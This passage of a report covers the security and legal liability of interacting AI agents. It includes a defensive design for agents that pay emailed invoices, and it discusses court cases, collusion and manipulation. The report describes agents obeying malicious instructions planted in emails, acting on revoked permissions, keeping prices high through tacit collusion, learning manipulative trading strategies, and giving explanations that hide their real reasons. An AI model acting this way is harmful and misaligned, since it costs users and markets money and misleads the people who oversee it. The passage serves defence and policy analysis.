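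Revoked permissions can also survive in memory, because many memory systems mark an old fact as invalid but keep it for later audits. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five systems by giving each a cancelled rule and its replacement. In one scenario, the cancelled rule had let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000. Two systems returned both rules and ranked the cancelled one higher in every scenario. Agents using those two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

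A provenance check would not have caught the old rule, because the organisation had written it. Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks whether a record is still valid each time an agent reads it. The guard works if the memory system shows that the rule has been cancelled, or if the two rules visibly conflict. For payments, keeping the limit in the payment service is safer, because an agent's memory can't change it there.

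Stopping a running agent may interrupt it after it has sent a payment but before it receives a reply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows how retrying the payment without checking can then pay twice. It is safer to treat the result as unknown until the bank confirms it. Restoring an agent from a saved state can also cause a double payment, because the agent may write a slightly different request that the bank treats as new. The restored state may also include a permission that someone has since revoked. Stopping agents also doesn't remove what they leave behind, such as the keys and code that let later agents back into OpenAI's software store.

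### A small team that reads email and pays invoices

Suppose a small firm wants AI agents to pay suppliers who send invoices by email. Anyone can email the firm, so the design should assume that the agent reading the emails will sometimes obey malicious instructions in them.

| Part | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Read the owner's request and write the plan | See text from emails |
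| Reader | Open emails and fill in a form | Write to shared memory, start agents or contact outsiders |
| Bookkeeper | Compare forms with purchase orders and propose payments | Open emails or change supplier records |
| Payment gateway, which is ordinary software | Check payments and send them to the bank | Accept instructions written as free text |

The division is stricter than in Peters-Gill and colleagues' banking test, where the agent that sends payments also reads the transaction history. A stranger may be able to add text to that history through a payment reference.

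The owner asks the team to pay this week's invoices for goods the firm has ordered. This is much safer than asking it to deal with the inbox, because the request fixes the action and the emails supply only the details. The coordinator writes its plan before the reader opens any email. The reader then starts a fresh session for each email and returns a form with a supplier number, an invoice number, an amount and a date. Software rejects anything that doesn't fit those fields and labels the form with the email's identifier.

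The bookkeeper receives the form as data, separately from its instructions, and proposes a payment. The gateway checks that the supplier is on the owner's list, that the amount matches an unpaid order, and that the day's payments total no more than €2,000. It takes the bank account from the firm's own records. Only the gateway holds the bank credential, and the bank limits that credential to the same daily total.

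The owner approves any payment above €500, any new supplier and any change of bank account. The gateway builds the approval screen from the actual payment, showing the recipient, account and amount. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes approval screens that show one agent's general aim while hiding another agent's payment call. It also recommends rejecting any request that isn't approved in time. The paper's list of threats is self-published and partly AI-generated, but both precautions take little effort.

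Approved payments wait for an hour in a queue called the outbox, where the owner can cancel them. Each payment has a fixed identifier based on the supplier and invoice numbers, so a second request for the same invoice can't cause a second payment. If the bank's reply doesn't arrive, the gateway checks the payment's status with the bank before trying again.

Suppose an attacker poses as a supplier and emails an invoice for €1,800 with a new bank account and hidden instructions for the agents. Even if the reader obeys the instructions, it can't pass on the new account number, because its form has no field for one. At worst, it returns a false invoice that happens to match a real order, and the money goes to the real supplier. If the attacker also took over the bookkeeper and forged purchase orders, the gateway would still pay only known suppliers, up to €2,000 a day. An owner who checked the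 account every Friday could find up to €10,000 in wrong payments after five working days, but would know which suppliers to ask for the money back.

The restrictions also stop some legitimate work. The team can't deal with a supplier who offers a refund, combines two orders or asks to change the delivery date, so those emails go to the owner. If 6 of 40 weekly invoices each need three minutes of attention, the owner spends 18 minutes a week on invoices instead of the two hours needed to handle all 40. A firm whose suppliers rarely send standard invoices would save much less time.

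If something goes wrong, the owner first revokes the gateway's bank credential, so that agents still running can't pay anyone. The owner then empties the outbox, stops every session and asks the bank which payments went through. The owner can use the email's identifier to find the forms, proposals and notes that came from it. Before the system restarts, a developer can replay the email in a copy that has no access to the bank.

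The developer should also attack the system before launch, revising the attacks when they fail, and then repeat the tests with a single agent behind the same gateway. If the single agent does just as well, the gateway is providing most of the protection, and the firm may not need the team of agents.

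## Who is responsible when interacting agents cause harm?

Even a well-designed payment gateway will sometimes let a wrong payment through, and someone then has to bear the loss. The agent can't, because it has no money of its own and no legal personality, so a court has to attribute its actions to a person or company, such as its user, a merchant, a payment firm or the developer. Contract law has fairly good tools for this. But competition law and market manipulation rules often depend on what people agreed or intended, and there may be no such agreement or intention when agents make the decisions.

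### A hotel booking nobody wanted

Suppose the traveller asks her assistant for a refundable room in Lisbon, and it books a non-refundable one for €300. A week later she has to cancel the trip and wants her money back.

In law, an agent is normally a person who has agreed to act for someone else, called the principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The rules for human agents are still a useful guide to how a court might reason. A human agent can commit a principal through actual authority, which is what the principal allowed, or through apparent authority, which is what the other side reasonably believed because of the principal's conduct. If the assistant presents a valid authorisation to spend €300 at this hotel, and the authorisation doesn't mention refunds, the hotel has good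 reason to think the traveller wants the room, regardless of her private instruction to the assistant.

Laws on electronic contracts can also bind people to agreements made by their programs. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. Under the federal E-Sign Act, a contract isn't invalid just because a program helped to form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it commits. The uniform act also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a merchant's program, such as typing 10 instead of 1. It doesn't clearly cover mistakes made by the buyer's own program.

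Singapore's highest court dealt with a more extreme mistake in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trader's program sold about 309 ether at 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, which the court held it had no right to do. The judges asked what the programmer had known or believed between the writing of the program and the trades, because the program could only follow its rules. That approach works less well for a language model, because the person who deploys one can't list in advance what it will do.

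Under a model law that the UN's trade-law commission adopted in 2024, one side can't rely on an automated action if it knew, or should have known, that the other side could not reasonably have expected that action. This rule might release a traveller whose assistant paid €3,000 for a €300 room, but a non-refundable booking is too ordinary to give the hotel reason to think the traveller wouldn't expect it. The model law has force only in countries that enact it.

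Merchants are responsible for their agents too. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If the hotel's agent had told the assistant that the room was refundable, the traveller would have a good claim against the hotel.

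| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller never mentioned refunds | The traveller | Very little |
| The assistant ignored a clear instruction | The traveller, at least at first | Whether she can recover it from the developer |
| The hotel's agent described the room wrongly | The hotel | Whether anyone kept the message |
| A planted instruction caused the booking | The traveller, merchant or payment firm | Whether the payment counts as unauthorised |
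| A thief used a stolen credential | The merchant or payment firm | Whether the traveller was careless, in countries where that matters |

Payment law protects users mainly against unauthorised payments. US law limits a credit-card holder's liability for them to $50, but a payment counts as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. A debit-card payment by someone the customer gave the card to generally counts as authorised until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. These rules were written for people and are hard to apply to an assistant with a stored card number. If the assistant is only a tool, the traveller made the payment herself, and if a court compares it to a person, she gave it the card. Either way, she would probably have to pay for its ordinary mistakes. She has a better case if an attacker's text caused the purchase,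 because she gave the attacker no authority. A signed mandate would help the merchant show what she had approved.

European consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, whatever the reason, but the rule excludes hotel rooms for specific dates.

The traveller would also struggle to recover the money from the developer. Its terms of service may limit its liability, and negligence law often doesn't cover purely financial losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not €300 spent on the wrong room. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. The traveller's best argument may be that the developer misdescribed the assistant or sold her a service that didn't work as promised.

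### Amazon and Perplexity

The main US court case about shopping agents is between Amazon, which doesn't want them in its store at all, and Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional Assistant that can browse and buy on a user's behalf. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and of covertly intruding into Amazon's store. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

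In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge considered Amazon's refusal decisive even if customers had allowed the Assistant into their own accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order eight days later and overturned it on 4 August.

The appeal judges based their decision on how the product works. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's browser handles all communication with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, because the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make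 ordinary users criminals for browsing with an AI tool.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges on the limits of their ruling: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray warns that a court might rule differently on an agent whose developer's servers contact a shop directly. The ruling therefore doesn't decide who pays for an unwanted purchase, though a court that treats the user as the shop's visitor may well treat the user as the buyer too.

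The Ninth Circuit rejected a further request from Amazon on 10 September, and Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relied on contract law instead of hacking law, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from its own servers. Amazon had also started blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions Amazon's customers have accepted.

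Relying on contracts shifts legal risk towards customers, because they accepted the terms. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. He points out that people could face serious liability for failing to check the terms of every site they visit, but also that Amazon had made its wishes clear and that websites need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

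The case is still at an early stage, and no court has made a final decision on whether Perplexity broke the law. At a hearing in November, the district judge suggested that at least one claim, about Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

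### High prices without an agreement

The two Lisbon hotels whose agents keep prices high may be in a safer legal position than the traveller. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements between firms. It also prohibits anticompetitive "concerted practices", in which firms have no full agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition. A hotel that watches its rival's public prices and responds to them breaks neither rule, even if both hotels end up charging more than they would under competition, as agents have done in experiments.

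In 1962, the legal scholar Donald Turner gave the classic reason for requiring an agreement. A court can order firms to stop exchanging promises, but it can't sensibly order them to set prices as if they didn't know how their rivals would respond. If a court told two hotels that had never communicated to "stop colluding", they would not know what to do differently.

The legal position would change if the agents exchanged messages. Under European Commission guidelines from 2023, firms can't escape liability for illegal pricing by arguing that an algorithm set the price. If two hotels' agents discussed a minimum price, the hotels would have trouble arguing that only their software had agreed. US courts look for a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and it is less clear whether an agent's messages could count as one if no manager knew about them.

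A message from a shared platform can be enough to implicate a firm in collusion. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian travel-booking system that told the agencies using it that discounts would be capped. The court held that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in the collusion unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the message to the authorities or offered other evidence, such as systematically giving larger discounts. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. With AI agents, a court would also have to decide whether a manager "knows" about a message that only the firm's agent has read.

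### Shared pricing software

When competitors use the same supplier, investigators can look for evidence beyond parallel prices. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to US landlords. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the government's allegation that competing landlords agreed to share confidential data through the software, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, and to use it to align their prices. Each landlord had its own contract with RealPage, but the government alleged that the landlords knew the software would move their rents together. It also alleged that some of the software's rules could override its normal calculations in ways that tended to raise rents.

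The settlement filed in November 2025 stops RealPage from using competitors' private data to calculate rents, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old and don't come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject recommendations, and any limit on price cuts has to match the limit on increases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025), so the case didn't produce a ruling on whether its conduct was illegal.

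It is unclear whether the RealPage settlement has final court approval. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) describes the court's approval in May as both final and preliminary. In July the US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for another defendant, the landlord Willow Bridge, still treated the RealPage judgment as not yet entered. The proposed judgment would forbid Willow Bridge to agree with other landlords, even tacitly, on which pricing product to use.

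These terms would do little about two hotels whose agents watch public prices, because the agents in the pricing experiments didn't need their rivals' confidential data. Buying the same product as a rival isn't illegal in itself, and in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025) the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. The guests who sued did not claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential information.

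California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, goes further in its definition of a common pricing algorithm, which includes any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 16729*). Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that the definition doesn't distinguish public data from private data. Two hotels that give each other's published prices to the same language model might therefore be using a common pricing algorithm. But the law applies only when firms use or distribute the algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or when someone coerces another firm into adopting its recommendations.

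AB 325 may matter most at the start of a lawsuit. Federal courts dismiss complaints that describe parallel prices and only assert that firms agreed. Under the new state standard, quoted in a California Energy Commission notice (2026), a complaint must make a conspiracy plausible but doesn't have to rule out that the firms acted independently. More plaintiffs may therefore get far enough to demand a firm's records. They would still have to prove an agreement or coercion. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith conclude in *AB 325 and SB 763* that the prohibited conduct is largely unchanged. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

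### Should the law ban the outcome itself?

The simplest argument for banning tacit collusion is that guests pay the same high price whether or not the hotels agreed on it. Requiring an agreement also made more sense when firms usually needed to talk to keep prices high. If agents can keep prices high without talking, that requirement will leave out more of the harm. Software also weakens Turner's objection, because an authority can test how an agent responds to a rival's price cut and order a firm to change that response, which it can't do with a manager's intentions.

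The arguments against a ban are mostly practical. High prices can have causes other than collusion, and tests for collusion can flag more competitive markets than collusive ones. A firm would also need to know the competitive price to comply, so courts would end up supervising prices.

US authorities have already tried something like this. The Federal Trade Commission can prohibit unfair methods of competition even when firms have made no agreement, and in the early 1980s it ordered four makers of petrol additives to stop practices that it thought kept their prices high. An appeals court overturned the order in 1984 because the Commission had shown neither collusion nor other oppressive behaviour, and because firms needed a clearer rule. Richard Posner's career shows how hard the question is. As a scholar in 1969, he argued that the law could punish tacit collusion. As a judge in 2015, he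 ruled for mobile phone companies accused of fixing the price of text messages, explaining that tacit collusion was not illegal.

A narrower rule would probably work better than a ban on high prices. It could require firms to test their pricing agents before using them, and to stop using any they know punish rivals for cutting prices. Hotels could comply without knowing the ideal price of a room. Some authorities can also act without proving an offence. Britain's competition authority can investigate a whole market and order changes, and Germany's has had a similar power since 2023.

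### A manipulative pattern that nobody designed

Suppose several funds' trading agents learn to buy a share, wait for trend-followers to push the price up, and then sell to them. No employee asked for this, and the funds never communicated. The trend-followers lose as much as they would if the funds had planned it.

US laws against market manipulation and securities fraud usually require evidence about someone's state of mind. The main rule against manipulating share prices covers trades that create activity or move the price in order to get others to trade. The law against spoofing applies only if the trader placed orders meaning to cancel them. The broader rule against securities fraud requires intent or, in most courts, extreme recklessness. Prosecutors have inferred intent from the design of a program. At the trial of Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the US spoofing law,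 his programmer testified that Coscia had wanted orders that would act "like a decoy". If an agent discovers a manipulative strategy on its own, there may be no such witness. The case could then depend on what staff did after they noticed the pattern, since a fund that saw it and left the agent running would find it harder to claim ignorance.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation relies less on intent than US law does. It prohibits trades that are likely to give misleading signals or hold a price at an artificial level, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed accepted practice. Regulators can fine a firm without proving that anyone meant to mislead, although EU rules on criminal manipulation require intent. The regulation should therefore be easier to apply to a single fund's agent. It is harder to apply when the misleading signal comes from the combined orders of five funds, each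 with a plausible reason for its own orders.

Rules that require firms to control their trading software avoid some of these problems, because a regulator can punish a firm for poor controls without proving manipulation. SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight Capital broke, requires a broker to keep direct control over its checks on orders. These checks must catch apparent mistakes as well as breaches of preset limits. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule applies to the broker, so a fund's agent faces these checks only when its order reaches a broker.

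The EU's MiFID II rules apply more directly to firms that use trading algorithms. They must notify their regulator, test their algorithms, monitor their trading for signs of manipulation and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The cancellation duty covers only a firm's own orders, and regulators are only discussing market-wide switches. Firms must also retest an algorithm after a substantial update. Those using language models may find it hard to decide which updates are substantial, since a supplier can change the model without any change to the firm's own software, and a new sentence in a prompt might affect trading more than a new line of code.

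These rules suit a malfunctioning agent better than a group of agents that interact badly. A fund can test its agent alone and find no problem, because the strategy is profitable only when trend-followers and other informed agents are present. Exchanges see orders from many firms and have a duty to look for abuse, but they can't see why each agent placed its orders.

### Records that connect an action to a company

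When interacting agents cause harm, a court needs to know which agent acted, who deployed it and what it had permission to do. A useful log would record the time, the instruction, the data the agent read, the model version, any human approval and the resulting action. It would also identify the deployer, because an agent's name is little help if nobody knows which company ran it.

For the hotel booking, such a log could show whether the assistant ignored the request for a refundable room or the hotel's agent described the room wrongly. For the pricing agents, it could show whether they exchanged messages or used a rival's private data, and whether a manager saw a warning. A trading log could connect orders from several accounts to one fund. EU transaction reports already include a code for the person or algorithm responsible for a trading decision, but not the prompt or news story behind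 it.

Shops also want to identify agents so that they can block them. Ropes & Gray notes that Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. Amazon makes a similar complaint about Muse. A label would help a court establish whether a person or an agent placed an order, but it would also let a shop exclude any agent it disliked. Developers may resist labelling their agents until the law is clear on whether shops can use the labels to turn away a customer's chosen assistant.

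A log can show that an agent made a purchase without showing whether the user or the developer is liable for it, and the agent's written explanation may not give the real reason for its action. The company that keeps the log may also have the most to lose from it. Signed entries make later changes easier to detect, but they don't prevent a company from recording very little. The Product Liability Directive contains one possible solution. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective. A similar rule for agents would give companies a reason to keep records that might count against them.
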